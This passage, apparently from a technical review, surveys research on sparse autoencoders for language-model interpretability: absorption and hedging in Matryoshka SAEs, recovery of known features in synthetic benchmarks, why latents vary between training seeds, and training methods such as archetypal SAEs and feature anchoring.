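Bussmann and colleagues found the expected difference between ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on words for girls and women, including names. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for individual names, but its general latent still fired on those names.

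The results on Gemma 2 2B, for SAEs with an L0 of 40, show a large improvement at a small cost in reconstruction.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs with five levels took about 50% longer to train, but their latents shared less information. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in Matryoshka decoder directions, against 55% for BatchTopK. On models trained to play chess and Othello, however, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse at high L0. On Gemma, changing the objective removed most of the absorption, which fits the view that the usual objective causes it.

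### Trading absorption for hedging

Each inner level of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so the extra losses encourage hedging. In the toy model above, the inner loss alone is lowest when the parent latent tilts 13° towards the child, even though the full dictionary has a latent for the child. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

As a remedy, they proposed multiplying the loss at each level by a weight β. They tested this with one parent and three children, each appearing on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The inner level had one latent, and training started from the correct dictionary. With the inner loss switched off, the parent's encoder row gained negative components of the children, which is absorption. When the inner loss alone determined the parent latent, the components were positive, which is hedging. At β = 0.25,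 the two effects nearly cancelled.

The cancellation can occur only in the encoder, because absorption does not change the parent's decoder direction. A lower β helps there by weakening the tilt.

A single weight also cannot suit every child feature. When three child features appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best single weight was about 0.17. With that weight, the parent latent still contained some of the most common child feature and slightly absorbed the rarest. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but have not tested this.

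Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's loss weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With ten seeds per setting, a multiple of about 0.75 did better than an ordinary SAE or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE at detecting concepts with single latents, avoiding splits and removing one concept without disturbing others, while absorption stayed low. Higher multiples did better on a related test, which removes a misleading cue such as gender from a classifier of professions, and they could not explain why.

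Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried lower weights for the inner levels and rejected them because absorption became worse. Their weights were proportional to the number of latents each level added. With their standard five levels, the innermost would get about 6% of the outermost level's weight, compared with 32% under the multiple of 0.75. The two results are therefore compatible, since a moderate reduction may help even though a much larger one does harm. Their weighted version also did worse on the test with misleading cues, which agrees with the later result.

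Neither weighting scheme addresses seed dependence. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting keeps the early latents general but does not guarantee that the same latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

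## Tests on data whose true features are known

A language model's true features are unknown, so low reconstruction error and agreement between runs are only indirect evidence that a dictionary is right. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems, Levine (2026) asks whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that only make the activations easier to describe. Researchers can answer this question on synthetic data, because they choose the true features and can compare every latent with them.

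When the true features are known, researchers can build an SAE that is correct by construction. Chanin used one as a control, with the 4,096 true feature directions as its decoder and the exact feature strengths as its activations. Other controls had random weights or shuffled decoder directions. A metric measures feature recovery only if the first control scores far above the others on it.

### An experiment with nested features

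The classical proofs that sparse data fix their dictionary require features to appear in well-spread combinations. Levine points out that network activations break this requirement because their features occur together. A problem in Levine's MAIS collection (short for "Math for AI Safety") therefore specifies an experiment: nest some features inside others, then count how often an SAE recovers, merges or splits them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, followed these steps:

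1. Draw 256 random directions in 64 dimensions as the true features, and group them into 128 pairs of a parent and a child.
2. Choose the share of pairs to nest. In a nested pair, the child can appear only with its parent.
3. Switch each feature on with probability 1/32. A nested child also needs its parent, so its frequency falls to 1/1,024.
4. Give each active feature a strength between 1 and 2, and add up the results.
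5. Train a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty on 262,144 such inputs, from 20 random starts per setting.

The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations. The full design has 165 settings, one for each combination of eleven values for the share of nested pairs, five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and three widths (128, 256 and 512).

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recovery | Every true feature has its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 |
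| Merge | A live latent lies within 0.05 of a mixture of two features, with at least 0.1 of each, and its cosine with either is at most 0.9 |
| Split | Two or more live latents have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same feature |

This definition of a merge includes absorption. The MAIS agenda proves that, for two nested features and ideal activations, the absorbing pair of latents from the four-feature toy model has the lowest loss. Mild hedging would count as a match instead of a merge, because the hedged direction (0.96, 0.29) in the earlier example has a cosine of 0.96 with the parent.

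### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

Plascencia completed 200 runs with the prescribed optimiser, which uses all the training inputs at every update. The runs cover ten of the 165 settings. None recovered the dictionary or contained a merge. Across the 200 runs, only 215 of a possible 51,200 features had a latent of their own at the 0.95 threshold. Splits appeared in five runs, each with 512 latents.

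The table gives averages for seven of the ten settings. "Best cosine" is the median, across true features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent.

| Pairs nested | λ | Width | Features matched | Best cosine | Latents active | True features active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 78 | 6.1 |
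| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 | 6.1 |

The SAEs learned something about the features, since the best match to a feature among 256 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.34. But they reconstructed the activations far better than they recovered the features, with a squared error of at most about 0.1% of the activations' squared length.

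Plascencia calls this combination of low error, poor alignment and dense activations the diffuse phase. The share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of true features that were active. This ratio was lowest for the SAEs with 512 latents, partly because their dictionaries were larger. By count, those SAEs used nearly 20 times as many latents as there were active features. These counts include negligible activations, because any value above 10⁻⁸ counts as active.

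The reconstruction error dropped sharply within a few thousand updates. The L1 penalty then fell very slowly as the decoder directions rotated toward the true features, but they stopped well short of them.

Two further tests used width 256 and λ = 0.003, the setting with the best alignment at that width. Doubling the training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Replacing the full-batch updates with ordinary minibatches of 4,096 inputs gave 0.739, and the score had levelled off after about 60,000 steps. The full-batch updates therefore did not cause the diffuse result, and stopping too early is unlikely to have caused it at this setting.

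The minibatch version was also 64 times faster, so Plascencia used it for all 165 settings. None of the 3,300 fits recovered the dictionary or merged two features. A third of the fits had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but the rest had enough. The best setting matched 4.6% of features.

### Why the objective may favour the dense code

The MAIS proof assumes ideal activations, which a one-layer encoder cannot produce here. Without nesting, an average input contains eight features. If a latent's encoder row points along its feature, the other active features add interference, typically about 0.5 in size, compared with true strengths of 1 to 2. If exactly the right eight latents fire, each with an error of that size, half the squared error is about 1.2.

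A dictionary unrelated to the true features can achieve a much lower loss. One example consists of 64 perpendicular directions and their 64 opposites. Each coordinate of an input is either positive or negative, so a ReLU encoder can reconstruct the input exactly by activating one latent from each opposite pair. The activations add up to about 28 on average, compared with 12 for the true strengths. At λ = 0.01, the strongest penalty in the experiment, the total loss is about 0.28. The sparse code, which has an error of 1.2 before any penalty, would have a lower loss only if λ were above roughly 0.07.

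The comparison is rough, because a trained encoder can reduce interference by pointing its rows slightly away from their features. Still, it suggests that at these penalties a dense code has a lower loss than the true features, in which case neither longer training nor a different seed would recover them. The measured activations fit this explanation, because in every setting in the table more latents were active on average than the 64 dimensions require.

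With ideal activations the order reverses, because the true dictionary would have no error and a penalty of only 0.12. The amortisation gap would then explain why the proof's prediction fails, but Plascencia leaves the cause open and lists the number of features, the finite sample and the course of training as other possible causes.

### Equal losses, possibly different dictionaries

Plascencia reports that the final losses of the 20 runs in each setting agreed to three decimal places, but does not compare their dictionaries. The agreement in loss is weak evidence that the dictionaries were alike. Rotating the 64 perpendicular directions in the example leaves the reconstruction exact and barely changes the penalty, so many different dictionaries have almost the same loss. At the weakest penalty, the loss is probably about 0.002, so three decimal places would hardly distinguish good solutions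 from bad ones.

The low match with the true features also does not show whether the 20 runs agree with each other, because they could have missed the features in the same way or in different ways. Plascencia has released trained weights, so anyone could compute PW-MCC for them.

The experiment also covers only one type of SAE, without resampling or an auxiliary loss, and one random draw of the 256 directions. Changing the share of nested pairs made little difference to alignment, but this does not show that nesting is harmless, because nesting also makes each child 32 times rarer and lowers the average number of active features from 8.0 to 4.1. Separating these effects would require a control with equally rare features that are not nested. With no recoveries in 200 fits, the overall recovery rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but with only 20 fits per setting, the upper bound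 for any one setting is 14%.

### Recovery when TopK has the right k

Song and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result with TopK. They measured recovery by computing PW-MCC between the SAE's dictionary and the true dictionary, instead of between two runs. Their simplest test used 16 true features, k = 3, eight-dimensional activations and an SAE with 16 latents. TopK scored 0.97, and a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. In eight dimensions, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 after the best pairing with the true features, so the L1-trained SAE had recovered little or nothing.

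They then varied the width, with eight active features per input and k again set to the true number.

| Latents | True features | Match with the true features | Match between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first row shows that two runs can disagree even though both have found nearly all the true features. Song and colleagues explain that when a dictionary has more latents than it needs, several of them can match the same feature about equally well, and each run may learn different ones. The two scores also differ in coverage, since the match with the true features uses only the best 80 latents, while PW-MCC includes all 160. If those 80 agreed between runs at 0.95, the other 80 would need to average only 0.59 to bring the overall score down to 0.77. The disagreement could therefore be almost entirely in latents that the data do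 not need.

In the second row, the dictionary is too narrow and both scores fall. PW-MCC was below the match with the true features in both cases, and Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound on recovery. But these tests used independently drawn features, and runs that hedge correlated features in the same way would violate the bound.

Frequency affects which features a narrow dictionary learns. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups, the most common of which appeared ten times as often as the rarest. An 80-latent SAE gave each group a number of latents roughly proportional to the 1.4th power of the group's frequency. By that rule, the most common group gets about 38 latents, fewer than half its number of features, and the rarest gets one or two.

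### Two larger benchmarks

Tang and colleagues tested more designs on their benchmark of 1,000 features, the Linear Representation Bench. The activations had 768 dimensions and the dictionaries had 16,000 latents. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest encoder row exceeded 0.95.

| Type | Features recovered | Mean best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
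| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 0.940 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 0.838 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0% | 0.205 |

The strict threshold exaggerates some of these gaps. The transcoder recovered fewer than a quarter of the features, yet its mean cosine was 0.838. The threshold does not explain the results in the last two rows, because 16,000 random directions would have a mean best cosine of about 0.15. Scoring encoder rows instead of decoder directions could still make an SAE look worse than it is. For example, an absorbing parent latent would fail this test even though its decoder direction is correct.

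SynthSAEBench is a more demanding test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, arranged 10,880 of them in hierarchies, and added weak correlations between features. About 34 features are active on an average input. Their SAEs have only 4,096 latents because they expect dictionaries for language models to also have fewer latents than there are features.

No design came close to perfect recovery across five seeds at each of several L0 values. Matryoshka latents were the best detectors, with an F1 score of about 0.88 on the features they matched. Linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A probe, like a row of a one-layer encoder, uses a single weighted sum of the activation, so the encoder's form cannot explain the whole gap. Part of the gap probably comes from the objective, which rewards hedging when a dictionary is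 too narrow.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that, at an L0 of 15, many latents that counted as dead still fired occasionally. They interpret this as the SAE settling into a poor local minimum. Using a separate auxiliary loss for each level of the Matryoshka SAE reduced the number of such latents and improved recovery, but did not eliminate the problem.

### Better encoders and better dictionaries

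More powerful inference does not reliably solve the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. When the same features shared fewer dimensions, and so overlapped more, reconstruction improved but the match with the true features got worse. The overlap apparently let the flexible encoder fit the data with wrong directions.

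Vitória Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) separated the encoder's effect from the dictionary's more directly by keeping an SAE's trained dictionary and replacing the encoder with a method that searches for the best activations on each input. Recovery still fell well short, but with the true dictionary the problem was solvable at every scale they tried. They conclude that the main obstacle was the learned directions, many of which were substantially wrong.

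The encoder still matters, because its activations determine how the dictionary learns. Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND, their model without an encoder, on SynthSAEBench. It matched the true features best at every degree of overlap. Removing the interactions that let active latents suppress overlapping ones reduced recovery, and the reduction grew with the overlap. BeFOND also has a different learning rule, so better inference probably explains only part of its lead over ordinary SAEs.

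### What separates recovery from failure

Crowding alone does not explain which tests succeeded. TopK recovered nearly all the features in Song and colleagues' simplest test, which had three active features in eight dimensions, a higher ratio than Plascencia's eight in 64. The amount of data does not explain the results either, since Song and colleagues used 50,000 inputs and Plascencia used more than five times as many. Hierarchy cannot be the main cause of the failures, because Plascencia's SAEs failed even without nested pairs.

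Control over the number of active latents fits the results better. TopK prevents the dense codes that Plascencia's SAEs learned, and Song and colleagues set k to the true number of active features. They report that recovery gets worse if k is too large or too small.

JumpReLU recovered nothing on Tang and colleagues' benchmark but performed almost as well as BatchTopK on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the penalty throughout training to reach a chosen L0. The same design can therefore succeed or fail depending on its settings, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

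SAEs trained with an L1 penalty can still recover the true features. In the four-feature toy model, an L1-trained SAE recovered perpendicular features that appeared independently and seldom together. On SynthSAEBench, with a controlled L0, L1-trained SAEs even matched the true directions best when each feature's strength varied widely from input to input, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

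The most direct test of this explanation would be to train TopK SAEs with k = 8 on Plascencia's data without nesting, alongside L1-trained SAEs with penalties well above 0.01. It would be quick, since the 20 runs of one setting took under ten minutes in the minibatch version.

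## Which latents change between runs

How often a latent fires affects how stable it is between runs, but explains only a small part of the difference in stability between latents. Barez and colleagues summarise the usual view that frequent latents with clear meanings are stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

### How frequency affects stability

Song and colleagues matched the latents of independently trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they fire.

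| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Average similarity rises steadily with firing frequency, but the lowest- and highest-frequency groups are tiny. Latents that fire fewer than 54 times per million tokens account for about a quarter of the total shortfall from perfect agreement, and the large middle group accounts for more than half. Similarity varies far more within each group than between group averages. If the spreads are standard deviations, differences between the groups account for about 6% of the variation, so a latent's frequency only weakly predicts whether it will reappear.

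Song and colleagues attribute the trend to how a dictionary allocates its latents between common and rare features. In their synthetic data, they divide the number of latents each group of true features receives by the number of features in the group. If the ratio is below 1, the group has too few latents, and different runs may represent different features from it. Near 1, each feature can have its own latent. Above 1, the group has spare latents, which runs may use differently. Common groups receive more latents, so all three cases can occur in one dictionary. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, trained on synthetic features with a long tail of rare groups, similarity rose with frequency, as it did in Pythia.

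This account fits the rare latents better than the common ones. If spare latents cause disagreement, the most common features should be less stable than moderately common ones, but the table doesn't show this. A language model may have so many features that even common groups rarely receive spare latents.

Paulo and Belrose found a less orderly pattern in a feed-forward block of the same model. They compared one SAE with eight others and counted how often its latents fired over 10 million tokens. The most frequent latents had matches in all eight others, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched latents fired more often than the shared ones. Song and colleagues studied the residual stream, which may explain the difference.

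*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for common features to be stable. The paper assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed true features, and that any two features sometimes occur apart. It proves that a dictionary with too few latents to represent every feature still approximately recovers the most common ones, provided its sparsity is suitable and its loss is close enough to the minimum. A larger dictionary recovers the same features and some rarer ones.

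They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. In dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, as the theory predicts if some features are common in both kinds.

When a dictionary has too few latents to learn every feature, replacing the rarest feature it learns with a slightly rarer one barely affects the loss. Suppose a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.5, as in a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, and all features are equally strong. Learning the 17,000th most common feature then lowers the loss by only 9% less than learning the 16,000th, so two runs could easily differ in which one they learn.

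### Word fragments and phrases

In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable average is 1,800 activations per million tokens, which falls in the second-highest row of the table above. A few very active latents may raise this average, but unstable latents as a group do not fire especially rarely.

The two groups differ more clearly in what they respond to. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used the description to predict whether the latent would fire in other passages. The table shows how often certain words appeared in descriptions that predicted firing with more than 70% accuracy.

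| Word in the description | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. One fires on words that contain "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium". Stable latents more often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "no longer" and related negations. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

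Some unstable latents combine apparently unrelated word beginnings, such as "Rum", "mist" and "of". This could happen if the dictionary has too few latents for all the word beginnings that GPT-2 represents. Each run would then have to group some of them, and many groupings might do about equally well, as with the colour and shape dictionaries in the earlier example.

The unstable share also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, but the decline was less regular in Pythia-160M. Early layers may represent more of a word's spelling and later layers more of its meaning, which could explain the decline.

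### Removing stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group contributes:

1. Choose N stable latents at random, or 4N unstable ones to compensate for their weaker and less frequent activations.
2. Set their activations to zero, leave the other latents unchanged and compute the reconstruction.
3. Measure the explained variance.
4. Replace GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.
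5. Repeat this for ten random selections at each N.

They also ran a version that rescales each reconstruction to its original length, since removing latents can shorten it.

Removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance slightly and had a modest effect on prediction. Removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. Based on average frequencies, a group of unstable latents fires about 1.6 times as often in total as a group of stable latents a quarter its size, so lower frequency does not explain the unstable latents' smaller effect. However, both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters greatly for a few unusual inputs would barely affect them.

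### Different directions in the same subspace

If a latent has no match in another run, that run's dictionary may lack the latent's direction altogether, or several of its latents may cover that direction together. In the following example, two runs each learn three latents in the same plane, and run B's directions are run A's rotated by 60°.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) |
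| Activations for (1.5, 0.87) | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Activations for (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every point in the plane, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so all six latents would count as unmatched. The two dictionaries have the same loss if the inputs are spread evenly over all angles. If the inputs instead cluster along run A's directions, where (2, 0) lies, run A needs fewer active latents and has the lower loss under a sparsity penalty.

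Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions uses, with lightly used dimensions counting for less. In samples of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for stable ones.

They then found that unstable latents occupy largely the same region in different runs, even though their individual directions change. The r dimensions that best captured one run's unstable latents captured another run's nearly as well as that run's own best r dimensions. A linear classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked about equally well on other runs.

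However, this region is large. An effective rank of 65% is about 500 dimensions, and a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of a typical direction's squared length. Overlap between runs is therefore stronger evidence when r is small, because little overlap would arise by chance.

### A plane with 20 features

To test whether a shared subspace could cause this instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, and the TopK SAEs used k = 8.

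The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched the true directions less well. Even so, the subspaces that different runs learned for them overlapped more than expected by chance. The same split appeared with other values of k and other dimensions for the shared subspace.

The experiment shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but not that the resulting dictionaries have equal loss. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so inputs with several plane features can have more than one sparse description. But about a third of the inputs contain exactly one plane feature and seven ordinary ones. If each ordinary feature uses one latent, only one of the eight active latents remains for the plane feature, so zero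 error requires a latent along its exact direction. With ideal activations and enough latents, the true dictionary would therefore have a lower loss than a rotated one.

A further test suggests that the data did contain the missing directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and added its contribution back to the residual. If the SAE has reconstructed the ordinary features correctly, this leaves only the plane feature. Grouping the results into 20 clusters partly recovered the true directions. However, explained variance did not improve when they fixed these directions in the decoder and retrained the encoder, probably because a one-layer encoder cannot reliably separate 20 directions that are only about 18° apart on average.

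Rotation within the plane also cannot fully explain the low reappearance rate. If a run has four evenly spaced latents in the plane, every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them, so the cosine is at least 0.707, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7. Unless this test used a stricter threshold, the learned latents must leave large gaps in the plane or point partly outside it, mixing the plane features with others.

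Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that seed dependence can arise from different choices of directions within a shared subspace, but they say their results do not prove this for every unstable latent in a real model. Their choice of cutoffs affects which latents count as stable or unstable, although the main trends held when they varied the cutoffs.

### Circles and other continuous features

Continuous features are a more natural source of ties, because no direction within them is special. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes two ways to represent a curve such as the circle for days of the week. A small group of latents can span the subspace that contains the curve and fire together on every point, or each latent can cover only one stretch of it. Either way, different runs can learn different latents, since many sets of directions span the same subspace and the stretches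 can begin anywhere. The paper proposes this as a natural cause of seed dependence.

Its SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B mostly fell between the two, spreading each curve over many overlapping, partly redundant latents. When the paper compared different SAEs, their decoder directions aligned only weakly, but their activations on inputs from a single curve aligned strongly. This suggests that different SAEs capture the same curve shape with different latents. But the comparison included different types of SAE, so it does not isolate the effect of the seed.

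*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* analyses a simple case with points spread evenly over a sphere. With ideal activations, an L1 penalty favours adding directions even when the dictionary already spans the whole space. As with a circle, rotating all the directions together leaves the loss unchanged. Real features can also involve many latents. Among 77 latents selected for responding to month names in one SAE on Mistral-7B, the 12 that contributed most to representing the months accounted for only 28% of the group's activation on those names.

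However, a finely divided circle would hardly affect the usual measures of stability. With eight evenly spaced latents, every direction on the circle is within 22.5° of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so two runs could place their latents at different points on the circle and still count as sharing all eight.

Latents may match less closely between runs when a feature has more dimensions. Michaud and colleagues found that when a feature varies in strength as well as direction, SAEs tend to use about two latents per dimension, one for each end of an axis. In three dimensions, a direction equally close to all three axes has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each. Latents along a rotated set of axes can therefore fall below the 0.7 threshold even though they span the same space.

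### Missing content, scarce data or a free choice

Paulo and Belrose interpret some unmatched latents as capturing content that a single run misses. They had a language model describe each latent, then scored the description by how well it distinguished 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that did not. Latents found in more runs had higher scores on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. The latent paired with it from the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose chose such pairs for their contrast, so the examples show that interpretable unmatched latents exist but don't establish how common they are.

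Gerasimov and colleagues' figures suggest that interpretable unstable latents are common. Assuming about 10% of latents were unstable, as in the main experiment, roughly two thirds of the unstable latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7, compared with about three quarters of the stable ones. But a score above 0.7 is weak evidence that a latent is interpretable. By their description, 12 of the test's 14 passages were chosen because they activate the latent, so always predicting that it fires would score about 0.86. Latents from SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 also received high-scoring descriptions.

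A run without a matching latent may also represent the same citations with a combination of latents, so the information is not necessarily missing. Leask and colleagues' stitching method could check this by testing whether adding the unmatched latent to that run's SAE lowers the SAE's error.

Lack of data probably explains why the rarest latents are unstable. Those in the first row of Song and colleagues' table would have fired only about 50 to 1,200 times in 500 million training tokens. But lack of data doesn't explain most of the instability in GPT-2 well, because unstable latents there fired about 1.8 million times on average in a billion tokens, and ten times as much training removed only a small part of the instability.

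Adding latents does not reliably reduce the share that is unstable between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, which is consistent with a shortage of latents causing the instability. But the share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Across all nine combinations of model and layer, it fell in four and rose in five.

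The best explanation for why unstable latents occupy similar regions in different runs is that each run ends up with one of several sets of directions that have nearly equal losses. This also fits the masking results, since the choice of set makes little difference to the loss when the latents contribute little to reconstruction. A shortage of latents could create some of these alternatives by forcing a run to group word fragments that would otherwise have their own latents. Nobody has shown that the alternatives in a real model have exactly equal losses, and in the synthetic plane their losses would differ if the activations were ideal.

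## Training methods that make dictionaries more reproducible

Two training runs with the same seed, data order and arithmetic produce identical dictionaries. This agreement gives no information about the network, because the second run only repeats the first. Agreement is informative when the dictionary stays the same despite a change that should not matter, such as different starting weights.

Most methods for increasing agreement between seeds add a constraint or an extra term to the loss, so that fewer dictionaries are equally good. Others combine several runs. In both cases the agreement may come from the method itself, so the resulting dictionaries also need to be compared with known features or tested on a practical task. Matryoshka SAEs, C2R and Tree SAEs also change the objective, but they target absorption rather than differences between seeds.

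### Building directions from the data

In an ordinary SAE, a decoder direction can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, allow only weighted averages of the data. They run k-means, a clustering algorithm, on the activations of an image model and keep the centres of 32,000 clusters as the rows of a matrix C. With one decoder direction per row, the dictionary is

D = WC,

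where each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. Training adjusts W and leaves C fixed. A relaxed version, D = WC + Λ, adds a small free correction Λ whose size cannot exceed a limit δ.

The table shows results for dictionaries of 2,000 latents on the image model DINOv2. Agreement is the mean cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, as in PW-MCC. Convex NMF is an older factorisation method that also builds its directions from data points.

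| Method | Agreement between runs | Explained variance | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% | 141.6 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.710 | 83.9% | 86.8 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% | 5.9 |

The relaxed version produces much more agreement between runs and reconstructs almost as well. Its drawback is a lower stable rank (last column), which falls when many directions share a common component. If all directions have length 1, a stable rank of 5.9 means that a single axis holds about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. The highest cosine between two directions also rises from 0.73 to 0.97, so some latents become near-duplicates. Fel and colleagues consider the low rank useful structure. The shared axis would add only about 0.17 to the cosine between two latents from different runs, so it does not explain the agreement.

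The starting point might explain the reproducibility. In the published pseudocode, W begins as the identity matrix, so each latent starts at the cluster centre with the same index. If every run uses the same centres, all runs start with the same decoder even if their seeds differ, which is close to fixing the seed. Training an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres would show how much the constraint contributes.

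Fel and colleagues checked their dictionaries in two other ways. For each class of an image classifier, they found the latent closest to the direction the classifier uses to detect the class. With 32,000 latents on the model ConvNeXt, the average cosine between the two was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the loosest archetypal version. With 512 latents, that version scored 0.12, below TopK. This test may favour directions built from data, because cluster centres probably resemble class averages, and classifier directions often do too.

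The second check used collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. Fel and colleagues gave each dictionary one latent per object and measured how accurately the best latent detected each object. On DINOv2, TopK scored 0.81 and the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.94. Always answering "absent" would score 0.56 with 9 objects and 0.80 with 20, so TopK had learned little. K-means alone scored 0.77, which suggests clustering does not explain the improvement. This is the best evidence that the constraint helps an SAE find real structure, at least in images. On text, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs.

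### Anchoring latents to known directions

If a researcher already knows some of the features, the loss can hold a few latents close to them. For p known directions a₁, …, aₚ, Tang and colleagues add

λ Σᵢ (‖eᵢ − aᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ − aᵢ‖²),

where i runs from 1 to p, and eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder row and decoder direction of latent i. They call this feature anchoring. The anchored latents agree between runs by design, so the question is whether anchoring improves the others.

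On the Linear Representation Bench, Tang and colleagues anchored some of the true features and scored only the rest. Recovery rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK, from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK and from 23.6% to 25.1% for transcoders. JumpReLU still recovered nothing, although its mean best cosine rose from 0.24 to 0.33. Anchoring some features therefore only slightly improves an SAE's recovery of the others.

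The gain looks much larger on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. Tang and colleagues averaged the CLIP vectors of all images in each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used 30 of these class means as anchors and treated class means as the true features when scoring. Recovery by a TopK SAE rose from 0% to 24%, and the mean best cosine similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.85.

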